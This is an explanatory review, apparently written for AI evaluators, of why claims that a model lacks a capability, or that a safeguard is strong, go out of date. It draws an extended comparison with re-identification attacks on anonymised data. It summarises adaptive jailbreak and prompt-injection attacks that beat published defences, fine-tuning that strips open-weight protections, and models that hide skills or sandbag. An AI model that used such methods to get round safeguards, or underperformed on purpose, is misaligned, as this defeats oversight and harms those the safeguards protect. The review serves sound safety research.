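Most tests of AI agents stop each attempt after a fixed number of tokens to keep costs down. Until late 2025 this rarely affected the result, because models tended to lose track of long tasks and waste any extra tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that newer models can productively use 10 to 50 times the usual token limit. In tests that AISI ran alongside the security company Irregular, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average attempt at the higher limit cost about $10 and none cost as much as $60, which almost any attacker could afford. Testers spend more because they have to repeat many tasks several times to get a reliable estimate.

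AISI's *More compute, more capability* provides the cleanest measurement of a single model. AISI defines a time horizon as the length of task at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, which is stricter than METR's definition. For one recent model, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the horizon on narrow hacking tasks from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. On average, each doubling of the budget made the horizon roughly 50% longer.

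This happens because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI found that the fewest tokens an agent needed to complete a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need. A task that takes a person an hour takes an agent millions of tokens, and one that takes a week takes billions. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for safety. AISI's simulated attack on a company network, "The Last Ones", would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so every model would have failed a test capped at 10 million, including those that could complete the attack with a larger budget.

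Outside hacking the picture is mixed. McFadyen and colleagues compared the budgets that evaluators usually allow with much larger ones.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Humanity's Last Exam*, expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| *FrontierMath*, advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| *TerminalBench*, command-line tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
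| *SWE-Bench Pro*, software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| *HealthBench*, medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gains at the bottom of the table have different explanations. Evaluators already allow large budgets for software engineering, so McFadyen and colleagues could only increase them by less than a factor of two. On the medical questions, a budget more than 600 times as large made almost no difference, which is much better evidence than the software engineering result that the model had reached its limit under that method. The mathematics result is uncertain because it rests on only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

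In its software tests, METR also found that raising the token limit for Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the time horizon. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that ran out of tokens on about 81% of the hacking exercises it failed in one benchmark, yet gained almost nothing from a much larger budget. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a model was about to succeed just because it ran out of tokens, and have to test it with a higher limit to find out.

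AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit, and does little when feedback is weak or missing. If so, negative findings about hacking should go out of date faster than those about laboratory biology, where checking a step can take days of lab work. None of these compute-budget experiments tested biological tasks, so this remains a guess.

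### Fine-tuning and deliberately hidden skills

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, made their own positive controls by hiding skills in models on purpose.

Researchers trained a capable model on two kinds of example. They paired prompts containing a secret password with strong answers, and prompts without it with answers from a much weaker model. In the coding experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters learned to write code as badly as one with 1 billion unless it saw the password. The researchers then tried to recover the skill without the password. Since they knew how well the model did with it, they could measure how much of the skill each method recovered.

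For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each example contains little information. Training on one kind of problem also unlocked others, including some that the researchers had locked with a different password. When the researchers had no good examples but could score the model's answers, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers, often recovered most of the skill.

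Elicitation also clearly failed in some cases. When the researchers trained the locked model on examples from a weaker model, it overtook that model but stayed below its own true level, however many examples they used. On a task that required explaining what was wrong with a piece of code, even training on good reference answers left the locked model well below its true level. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that it couldn't imitate those answers well. Reinforcement learning also needed a reasonable starting point, because it has nothing to reward if the model never produces a good answer.

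Fine-tuning is therefore least reliable when the model is better at the task than anyone who could write examples for it. Developers can hire experts to write good examples when they are testing whether a model can help amateurs repeat known techniques, but not when they are worried about abilities beyond those of human experts.

The successes may also overstate how well fine-tuning works, because the researchers chose how to hide the skill. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that if a skill is easy to recover, success may show only that it was poorly hidden. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that skills may be harder to elicit from models that underperform for their own strategic reasons than from password-locked ones.

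Attackers can afford the computing for fine-tuning. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning for the techniques they surveyed typically used less than 1% of the computing for the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. If training GPT-4 cost $50 million, an estimate they cite, 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000. Good training data can cost far more. One technique in their survey used only about 0.001% of the original computing, but people had to check 800,000 steps of mathematical reasoning, which would take more than 1,100 hours at five seconds a step.

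### Measuring gains in training compute

A ten-point gain in mathematics and a ten-point gain in general knowledge may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson and colleagues tried to put such gains on one scale with the compute-equivalent gain: how much more computing developers would have needed during the original training to get the same improvement. If a model trained with compute C performs as well after an enhancement as a plain model trained with compute C′, then

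compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Researchers had a small version of GPT-3 produce 100 solutions to each mathematics problem and trained a second model to pick the best. The combination beat a version of GPT-3 that had taken about 26 times as much computing to train, so the compute-equivalent gain was above 26. The combination also used about 200 times as much computing for each answer. Asking a model to reason step by step gave a gain of about 9 on some benchmarks. Training a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools gave a gain of more than 20 on some tests but none on translation.

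Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5, and several were above 20. These numbers were a useful warning in December 2023, when few discussions of AI progress took such techniques into account. But they are rough, because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on papers by researchers who had good reason to choose flattering benchmarks. The ratio can also become enormous when extra training barely helps with a task. One of their calculations gave a gain of 1.2 million, and they describe some of their estimates as implausibly high. They also suspect that the benefits shrink when people combine techniques on the same task, so gains of 9 and 26 would probably combine to less than 234.

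Developers now build many of these techniques into their models before release. When someone retests a 2026 model, asking it to reason step by step won't improve its results much, because it already does so.

### How fast the gap grows

There is no good evidence for how much a fixed model's measured capability rises each year. Davidson and colleagues left that question to future research. Eli and Joel took it up in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* but warned that their draft contained a lot of guesswork.

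The published retests can't easily fill the gap. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 5% to 100% in two months, but Google's researchers mostly used techniques that Meta could have used in April. The jump therefore shows how poor the original test was, and is little evidence of how quickly elicitation methods were improving. DeepMind's higher score came from a different way of counting. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that important models did significantly better on that software benchmark when Epoch AI retested them in February 2026. But Epoch AI had changed the scaffold, the test environments and the token limits together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. Retests with dramatic results are also more likely to attract attention than ones that change nothing, which makes METR's null result especially valuable.

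AISI estimated that the time horizons of leading models on its hacking tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. That trend compares each new model with earlier ones, so it can't be used to predict how quickly better elicitation will improve a single model's results. Newer models also gain more from extra computing than older ones did, so a safety margin based on how much an old model improved may be too small for its successor.

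The evidence supports an estimate of how capability rises with spending, at least for hacking. If the 50% gain per doubling held and the price of running that model fell tenfold, an attacker could use ten times as many tokens for the same money. The model's time horizon would then be about four times as long, even without a better method. The developer of a hosted model controls its price and can limit its use, but the cost of running an open-weight model depends on hardware and on how efficiently other people learn to run it.

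That calculation relies on one model and a narrow set of tasks, and METR's results show that it wouldn't carry over to all software work. It also leaves out new scaffolds and training methods, whose effects are harder to predict. A developer who has already used a large budget, a well-tuned scaffold, repeated attempts and fine-tuning has less reason to expect a big surprise than one who asked each question once. But even the first developer has no measured annual rate for calculating how long the finding will last.

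## How safeguards reported as strong fell to later attacks

A claim that a safeguard is strong, like a claim that a model lacks a capability, can go out of date as methods improve. Attackers can also study the safeguard and design an attack for it, which researchers call an adaptive attack.

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 published jailbreaks and trains a filter that blocks 990 of them. The 1% failure rate is weak evidence of how often attackers will get past the filter after release. People wrote those prompts to beat older systems, and an attacker whose first prompt fails will change it and try again.

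### The lesson from image classifiers

Tiny changes to a picture can make an image classifier, a program that labels pictures, get the label wrong. Attackers usually find these changes with the classifier's gradient, which shows how each small change would affect the answer. Some defences hid or scrambled the gradient, so the standard attacks failed and the classifier looked secure.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that lacked a mathematical guarantee, all from a major machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers developed attacks that overcame them. Other researchers then adopted five warning signs of the problem as a test that new defences should pass. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), Popovic, Paudel and colleagues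 pointed out that the signs don't cover every case, so a defence could pass the test and still be weak.

### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found the same mistake in work on language models. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 published defences. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in an email or web page so that a model reading it does something its user never asked for.

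The team used four classes of attack: gradient-based methods, reinforcement learning, automated search and human red-teaming, for which they ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. The team chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence and checked the successes by hand. The table shows four defences against prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Result against known attacks | Result against adaptive attacks |
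|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text the model should trust | As low as 1% succeeded | Over 95% succeeded |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after any outside text | As low as 1% succeeded | Over 95% succeeded |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% succeeded | 96% succeeded |
| Data Sentinel | Uses a hidden test to check whether outside text has changed the model's task | Missed almost none | Failed in every case |

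Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The best of the filters, PIGuard, still let through 71% of attacks. Keeping a defence's workings secret helped only a little, since an automated search beat a defence called MELON 76% of the time with no information about how it worked and 95% of the time with full knowledge.

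On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. The human success rate is a fair guide to what happens when one person can share a working prompt with everyone else, but it overstates what a single attacker could do.

Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power, and they didn't try to measure how hard each defence was to break. In some tests they gave the attack program the filter's confidence score, which a real attacker might not see. Their results show that the original near-zero rates were badly wrong for determined attackers, but not how much the defences would slow down anyone else. They still recommend filters for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

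### Protections built into open weights

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's filters and account monitoring, so any lasting protection has to be in the weights. Researchers have tried tamper-resistant training, meant to make safeguards survive further training, and unlearning, meant to remove dangerous knowledge.

*Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) introduced RepNoise, which pushes a model's internal representations of harmful material towards random noise. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced TAR, which combines unlearning with training against simulated attacks. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) retested both. A later method, SEAM, is designed so that harmful fine-tuning ruins the model's general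 abilities. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested SEAM and TAR.

| Protection | Original claim | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| RepNoise, May 2024 | The model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples | December 2024: at two training settings, the worst of five reruns was about as harmful as the unprotected model |
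| TAR, August 2024 | Two of three attacks left the score on hazardous biology questions near the 25% expected from guessing; the other raised it to about 45% | December 2024: all three attacks reached over 60% in the best of five reruns |
| SEAM, 2025 | Harmful fine-tuning would leave the attacker with a useless model | May 2026: an attack without fine-tuning raised the share of harmful requests answered from at most 2% to between 73% and 96% |

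Qi and colleagues got the RepNoise and TAR results in the table by repeating the original attacks with the original code. For RepNoise, the only change was to shuffle the training examples. The published results fell within the range of the reruns, so the original teams had reported them accurately. But an attacker can run the same attack five times and keep the best result, so a single run can make a protection look much stronger than it is.

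TAR's first version also scored over 45% on the biology questions, without any retraining, when the testers changed their format. It still had much of the knowledge it was supposed to have unlearned. TAR's developers independently found a mistake in their training data and released a corrected version, which no longer had this weakness. But the new version often gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?", and it scored 4.8% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the unprotected model.

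The SEAM result is slightly different because the claim was about fine-tuning and the successful attack didn't use any. The claim could therefore be true even if SEAM gives little protection, since attackers can choose another method. Kuo and colleagues counted a request as answered if any of up to 96 variants of the attack worked, but even ten variants chosen in advance on practice questions succeeded at least 70% of the time. TAR resisted better in their tests, with success on one benchmark rising from 5% to 26%. Kuo and colleagues also proposed a new form of training, but it reduced the success of these attacks by only 10% to 20%.

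### How much retraining it takes

Papers on tamper resistance often report how many fine-tuning steps, or updates to the weights, a defence survives. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that these papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps. When other researchers test the defences, the best result is only several hundred steps.

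Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, tested six defences against an attacker who keeps fine-tuning the model. They applied the defences to four open-weight models and fine-tuned each protected model on 9,000 harmful examples for 3,375 steps, at three training speeds. All 72 runs made the model more harmful, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first third of the training, much as it did for the unprotected models.

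The count of 72 slightly overstates how uniform the defences were, because the smallest rise was only 0.02. On Meta's Llama 3.1, at the fastest training speed, all six protected models finished within 0.013 of the unprotected one. But on the Zephyr model, a defence called VAA kept harmfulness below 0.07 throughout. VAA also lowered Zephyr's general ability score from 0.66 to 0.43 before the attack. Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack only once at each speed, and they don't know whether VAA would survive a longer one.

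A harmful model is less useful to an attacker if the retraining has also made it less capable. Hossain and colleagues therefore counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on a general test by no more than 10%. They tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which had added protections, and searched for the best settings each time. For every model, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74 on the same scale.

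Even the more optimistic claims look modest when fine-tuning steps are converted into money. The forum post *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning in one study of a small model cost about $200. At that price per step, the attack by Zloczower and colleagues would cost about $70. Attacking a larger model would cost more, but according to the post, nobody has rigorously studied how tamper resistance changes with size. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data may work better than adding protections afterwards, though AISI found in October 2026 that even filtering did not necessarily withstand fine-tuning in protein models.

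### Hosted safeguards now take longer to break

The safeguards on some hosted models have improved a great deal. AISI measures this by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a range of malicious requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to get past the earlier system's biological safeguards, using a publicly known weakness. The later system took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as much expert effort, and required a new attack.

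AISI had still found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. The improvement was also uneven, because developers had concentrated on biological misuse. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the leader of AISI's red team, reports that the same model takes about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological requests but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. More capable models were not reliably harder to break, and AISI attributes the differences in difficulty mainly to how much work developers put into their defences.

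The most recent figures are for hacking. In 2026 AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied for testing GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. For GPT-5.6, released that July, the security company Penligent reports from OpenAI's safety document that AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing up to launch, some of them within hours. The seven hours in 2025 and six in 2026 are not evidence that progress had stopped, because they concern different kinds of misuse. Six hours would be a large improvement if hacking safeguards had previously been broken in about ten minutes.

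These times also depend on how much access the testers have. For its biological tests, OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards, versions of the model with some protections removed, and the reasoning of the monitoring models. It also switched off some protections so testers could examine others separately. An equally skilled outsider would probably need longer. AISI expects a novice to need far longer, at least until someone publishes a working attack.

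Better tools could reduce the time again. In February 2026, AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* described an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Anyone with a program like that could do seven hours of skilled work in much less time, even if the safeguard stayed the same.

Developers of hosted models can update their safeguards after an attack succeeds. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that government testers' attacks led Anthropic to redesign part of its filtering system, and that OpenAI fixed two flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day. OpenAI also updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after the six-hour jailbreak, but The Decoder says AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked. The six-hour figure therefore applies to the earlier safeguards, and there is no comparable figure for the updated ones.

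### What expert time can support

A successful attack that took a few hours shows only that the safeguard can be broken that quickly. Another team might find an easier route and take less time. Bowen and colleagues similarly say that tests of a protected model give only a lower bound on the harm it could do.

Ratings for household safes are a useful model for reporting how strong an AI safeguard is. Qi and colleagues give the example of the TL-15 rating, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. People understand that a safe with this rating can still be opened.

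An equivalent claim for a hosted model might read, "In July 2026, four experts who could see our filters' scores each spent 40 hours looking for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, and none found one." This wouldn't show that a fifth expert would fail, but it is much more informative than a 1% success rate on old jailbreaks. Readers could judge whether a likely attacker would have more time, skill or access than the four experts, and would know not to apply the result to hacking or to a later version of the filters.

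For an open-weight model, the developer could report the successful attack that needed the fewest resources across many runs and several classes of attack, and how much general ability the model lost. On present evidence, successful attacks on small models often need few resources.

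## Data releases undone by linkage, and the rules that followed

Hospitals, companies and governments have long published personal data with names and addresses removed. Later attacks disproved some of their assurances of anonymity, much as later attacks defeated AI safeguards. In a linkage attack, someone matches the nameless records to another dataset that has names. Privacy researchers call whatever the attacker knows from outside the release "auxiliary information".

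### A governor's hospital record

In the 1990s the Group Insurance Commission, which arranged health insurance for Massachusetts state employees, gave researchers hospital data on about 135,000 patients. It had removed the names but kept each patient's date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code. William Weld, then the governor, assured the public that removing the names protected patients' privacy.

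Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, recounts that in 1997 Latanya Sweeney, a graduate student at MIT, paid $20 for the voter roll of Cambridge, where Weld lived. Six voters on the roll had his date of birth. Three of them were men, and of those three only Weld lived in his ZIP code. Sweeney found a hospital record with the same date of birth, sex and ZIP code, and sent the governor his own diagnoses and prescriptions.

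The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) cited Sweeney's work when it wrote the privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which hospitals have had to follow since 2003. One way to comply, called Safe Harbor, is to remove 18 kinds of identifying detail. A hospital can then release the year of a patient's birth, but not the month or day. It can release no more than the first three digits of the ZIP code, and only if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. Barth-Jones calculates that under these rules, 7,299 other people would have had the same released details as Weld.

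### k-anonymity and its repairs

Safe Harbor prescribes the same deletions for every dataset, whereas k-anonymity, which Sweeney set out in a 2002 paper, fits them to the data. The publisher first decides which details an attacker might already know, such as age and ZIP code. These are called quasi-identifiers because none of them identifies a person alone, but several together may. The publisher then removes them or makes them less precise until every combination in the release is shared by at least k records.

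In this invented example, a hospital publishes only the two right-hand columns.

| Patient | Age and ZIP code on file | Age and ZIP code released | Diagnosis released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 31, 02138 | 30–39, 0213* | Asthma |
| Beth | 34, 02139 | 30–39, 0213* | Influenza |
| Carl | 38, 02138 | 30–39, 0213* | Stomach ulcer |
| Dan | 52, 02141 | 50–59, 0214* | Cancer |
| Ed | 57, 02142 | 50–59, 0214* | Cancer |

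The smaller group has two people, so k is 2. Someone who knows Ann's age and ZIP code finds three rows that might be hers and can't tell which one is. But a neighbour who knows that Dan is in the data learns that he has cancer, because both rows that might be his list that diagnosis.

In 2006 computer scientists proposed l-diversity to deal with this. Its simplest form requires every group to contain at least l different values of the sensitive detail. The hospital could meet this requirement with l = 2 by merging all five patients into one group, aged 30 to 59 with ZIP codes beginning 021. Dan's neighbour would then see four possible diagnoses.

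A group can be diverse and still reveal a lot. Suppose 1% of a hospital's patients have HIV, and one group in its release contains two patients, one with HIV and one with a broken arm. The group meets the standard for l = 2, but an attacker's estimate that a given member has HIV rises from 1% to 50%. A group with three different stomach diseases would also pass, but an attacker would learn that every member has a stomach disease.

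The next repair, t-closeness (2007), requires the mix of diagnoses in each group to stay within a distance t of the mix in the whole table. An attacker who finds someone's group then learns little more about that person than about patients in general. But researchers also lose much of what they wanted from the data, such as how disease varies with age.

All three standards apply to one table at a time. Suppose Ann visits two hospitals and both publish tables. In one, her group's diagnoses are asthma, influenza and a stomach ulcer. In the other, they are asthma, diabetes and a broken arm. Anyone who knows she went to both can conclude she has asthma. One proposed fix, m-invariance, prevents this when a single hospital publishes updated versions of its own table, by keeping the set of diagnoses in each patient's group the same. It doesn't help when another hospital publishes a table the first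 hospital doesn't know about.

### Film ratings as fingerprints

k-anonymity also requires the publisher to know in advance which details are quasi-identifiers. That is hard enough for hospital records, and nearly impossible for a list of everything someone has watched or bought.

In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, released 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. It had removed everything except the ratings and their dates. Netflix said on the contest's website that even subscribers who knew all their own ratings "probably couldn't identify them reliably" in the data, because it had released only a small sample and altered some of it.

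Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, tested how much an attacker would need to know to identify someone. Their program compares a few ratings the attacker knows with every record in the release. A match on an obscure film counts for more than a match on a popular one. The program selects a record only if its score exceeds the second-best by at least 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores. This guards against picking the wrong person when the right one isn't in the sample.

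The attacker could single out 99% of the subscribers' records with eight ratings, even if two were completely wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough for 68% of records.

The mathematics explains why so few facts suffice. Suppose each fact the attacker knows fits a wrong record with probability q. After m facts, a wrong record still fits with probability qᵐ, so in a release of N records the expected number of false matches is at most about N × qᵐ. To keep that below a small number ε, the attacker needs

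m ≥ ln(N/ε) / ln(1/q)

If there are 500,000 records, each fact fits one wrong record in ten, and ε is 1%, the attacker needs eight facts. With ten times as many records, five million, the attacker needs only nine.

Narayanan and Shmatikov used public ratings from the Internet Movie Database, where many people post under their own names, to find matching records in the Netflix data. From those records they could infer people's apparent political views, among other things. Netflix cancelled a planned second contest in 2010, after a lawsuit and questions from the US Federal Trade Commission, but other people already had copies of the first dataset.

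### Pooled DNA

Geneticists used to consider pooled results safe to publish because they contained no individual records for anyone to match. A study of a disease might report, for several hundred thousand places in the genome, what share of its patients carried a particular variant.

*Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) showed how to tell whether a given person's DNA was in a pool. An attacker who has that person's genetic profile compares it with the frequencies of genetic variants in the pool and in a reference group. Each member of the pool shifts its frequencies slightly towards their own profile. In a pool of 1,000 people, the shift at any one place in the genome is far too small to notice, but it adds up over hundreds of thousands of places. Homer and colleagues could detect someone who had contributed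 less than 0.1% of the DNA in a mixture. If everyone in the pool had the same disease, the attacker would also learn the person's diagnosis.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) withdrew public access to such results in August 2008. According to *The Limits of Individual Identification from Sample Allele Frequencies*, the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, also tightened access. In November 2018 NIH reopened public access to summary results from most studies, but kept controls on those that the institutions involved considered sensitive. The attack still worked, but NIH had decided that the value of open results outweighed a small risk for most studies. A later review can therefore also find that a restriction was too strict.

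### Australia's billing records

On 1 August 2016 Australia's Department of Health published up to 30 years of medical and prescription bills for a random tenth of the population. The department said online that its measures would "ensure that patients and providers cannot be re-identified".

Those measures were more thorough than Netflix's. According to *Publication of MBS/PBS data* (2018), a report by the regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the department scrambled the identification numbers of patients and providers, gave only the year of birth, merged the states and territories into four regions, and removed rare treatments and patients over 100. It also shifted each patient's dates by up to 14 days. The scrambling was based on a method from the mid-1990s.

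On 8 September, about five weeks after the release, Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague (2016) reported in *Deanonymizing the Medicare Benefits Schedule (MBS) and Pharmaceutical Benefits Schedule (PBS) dataset* that they had recovered all the providers' numbers from public information. The department had used each real number as the starting point for a random-number generator. Such a generator always gives the same output from the same starting point, so anyone who identifies the generator can run every possible provider number through it and compare the results with the released data. The researchers later learned that people on Twitter had discussed the weakness weeks earlier.

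The department took the data down the same day, but people had already downloaded it about 1,500 times. When the department released the researchers' disclosure under freedom-of-information law in July 2026, it still blacked out the explanation of how to reverse the scrambling.

Better encryption would have protected the providers' numbers, but not the patients. In *Health Data in an Open World*, Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague (2017) identified patients without decrypting anything. Teague first looked for herself among the 17,310 women in the data who were born in the same year as her. Adding the birth years of two of her children left 59 women, and adding her home state left 23. None of them matched the children's exact birthdays, allowing for the shifted dates, so Teague wasn't in the sample. If she had been, these ordinary facts would probably have identified her.

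More than 55,000 women in the data had a unique combination of birth year and childbirth dates. Shifting the dates by up to 28 days instead of 14 would still have left about 30,000 women with unique combinations. Shifting them by up to 90 days, enough to spoil many studies of pregnancy, would have left more than 9,000.

The researchers then tried 43 searches based on news reports and online biographies of politicians, footballers and other public figures. Seven returned a single matching record. A 10% sample should contain about four of 43 people, so some of the seven may have been coincidences. For some people, however, separate billing figures for the whole population showed that nobody else in the country fitted the details.

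The regulator, the OAIC, found that providers had been "reasonably identifiable" but patients had not, because identifying patients would take extensive work and the risk to any given patient was extremely low. Culnane and colleagues thought that anyone with roughly an undergraduate computing degree could do that work. Both could be right, since the OAIC was considering the risk to a typical patient and the researchers were asking whether an attacker could find anyone at all. The department had made a stricter promise, that patients "cannot" be identified, and seven probable matches are enough to discredit it.

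Afterwards the department allowed only approved research organisations to use the data, under formal agreements, and stopped publishing linkable billing and prescription records. The government also proposed making it a crime to re-identify people in its published data, but the bill failed. *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off* (2019) describes how the same researchers later identified people in another data release, public-transport records from the state of Victoria. The researchers called this a predictable result of the federal government's refusal to accept that patients had been identifiable.

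### A fixed stock of outside information

In all four cases, the publisher judged the release's safety by the information it expected attackers to have. The Massachusetts commission didn't account for a voter roll that listed dates of birth, and Netflix didn't account for a public website where its subscribers also rated films. Geneticists hadn't expected an attacker to have a patient's genetic profile. Australia's health department had considered what outsiders might know, but underestimated what they could do with childbirth dates and sports injuries.

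k-anonymity and its successors wrote this assumption into their definitions. Each required the publisher to sort details into those an attacker might know and those that were secret. Narayanan and Shmatikov object that the boundary is different for every person. A film rating is secret for one subscriber and posted online by another.

Even a correct list goes out of date, because every later leak, public register or social-media post adds to what attackers can match with the published table. Narayanan and Shmatikov also point out that one successful match makes future ones easier. If someone has linked a subscriber's name to a viewing history, the subscriber can't safely discuss the same films under a new pseudonym.

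Outside information was only part of the problem. The Australian provider numbers were poorly scrambled, regardless of what attackers knew, and the attack on pooled DNA required a new statistical method as well as outside information. AI evaluators can likewise be surprised by attackers' private training data and by new elicitation methods.

### The sceptics' case

Some specialists think these stories have made re-identification look much easier than it is. Barth-Jones argues that the voter roll couldn't have proved that the hospital record was Weld's. It listed 54,805 people, about 55% of Cambridge's population, so a man who wasn't on it might have had the same date of birth and ZIP code. If n men born in the same year lived in Weld's ZIP code, and birthdays fall evenly through the year, the chance that none of the others shared his is

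(364/365)ⁿ⁻¹

Barth-Jones estimates that n, the number of other men Weld's age, was between 150 and 175, which makes the chance that none of them shared his birthday only 62% to 66%. That range is too low because it counts men on the roll, whom Sweeney had already ruled out. Barth-Jones estimates that about 35% of the city's adults were missing from the roll. If the same share of men Weld's age were missing, only about 60 remained, and the chance that none of them shared his birthday was about 85%.

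Barth-Jones's better argument is that Sweeney didn't need the voter roll. Weld had collapsed at a graduation ceremony in May 1996, and newspapers had reported his hospital, his tests and his diagnosis of influenza. Those facts alone would have identified his record. Most patients aren't in the news, so Weld was an unusually easy target. But news reports are also auxiliary information, and removing names didn't protect against them.

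The sceptics also dispute how many people are at risk of re-identification. Sweeney estimated that the combination of date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code was unique for 87% of Americans. *Improving HIPAA De-identification Public Policy* (Barth-Jones, 2016) compares this with later figures of 63% and 28%. Sweeney's own estimate for the less precise details that Safe Harbor allows was 0.04%, or one person in 2,500.

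*A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) covers the 14 published attacks its search found that had identified people, excluding those on genetic data. On average the attackers identified about 26% of the records, but many of the datasets were small, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 5% to 48%. Only two attacks were on data de-identified to an existing standard, and only one of those was on health data. In that test, which HHS commissioned, a team bought commercial data and used it to try to identify about 15,000 hospital patients whose records met the Safe Harbor standard. The team correctly identified two, or 0.013%.

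The review also qualifies the Netflix result. The 99% figure assumes that the attacker already knows eight of a subscriber's ratings. When the researchers relied on what 50 users of the film database had posted publicly, they found two matches, which nobody confirmed.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* makes a similar objection to one of Sweeney's later studies, which used dates of birth, ZIP codes and sex to identify volunteers in a public genome project. The Forum argues that such cases show a need for better practice, not that de-identification has failed.

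### Replies to the sceptics

El Emam and colleagues called the evidence insufficient and didn't claim to have shown that the standards work. They thought it plausible that enough unpublished attacks existed to change their averages in either direction. For example, 23 unpublished attacks that each identified 10% of the records would lower the overall average significantly. El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2015), in a *Correction*, added that El Emam had founded Privacy Analytics, a company that sells de-identification services. This is a reason to want more tests by people without a stake in the results, though it doesn't change the numbers.

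The test on 15,000 patients covers one method and the data on sale at the time. It has the same limit as 300 failed attempts to elicit a capability with one prompt. A low rate can also expose many people in a large release. At two in 15,000, a release covering 2.5 million patients would expose about 330.

Setting aside attacks on data that didn't meet a standard is also a problem. HHS wrote Safe Harbor partly in response to the Weld attack, so the Massachusetts data could hardly have complied with it. If regulators tighten the standard after every successful attack, the attacks on record will mostly be on data that fails the current standard, which will look strong whether or not it will survive the next attack. Netflix had less excuse, because it released exact dates three years after HIPAA's rules had shown that dates were risky.

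Safe Harbor's list mostly covers demographic details, contact details and account numbers. But Sweeney told Health Data Management, in *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards*, that any unique combination of facts can identify a person if it appears both in the release and in a dataset with names. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, traced this idea back at least 60 years. *Risks to Patient Privacy* reports that researchers re-identified patients in hospital data from Maine and Vermont, and that most states follow some version of Safe Harbor when they release such data.

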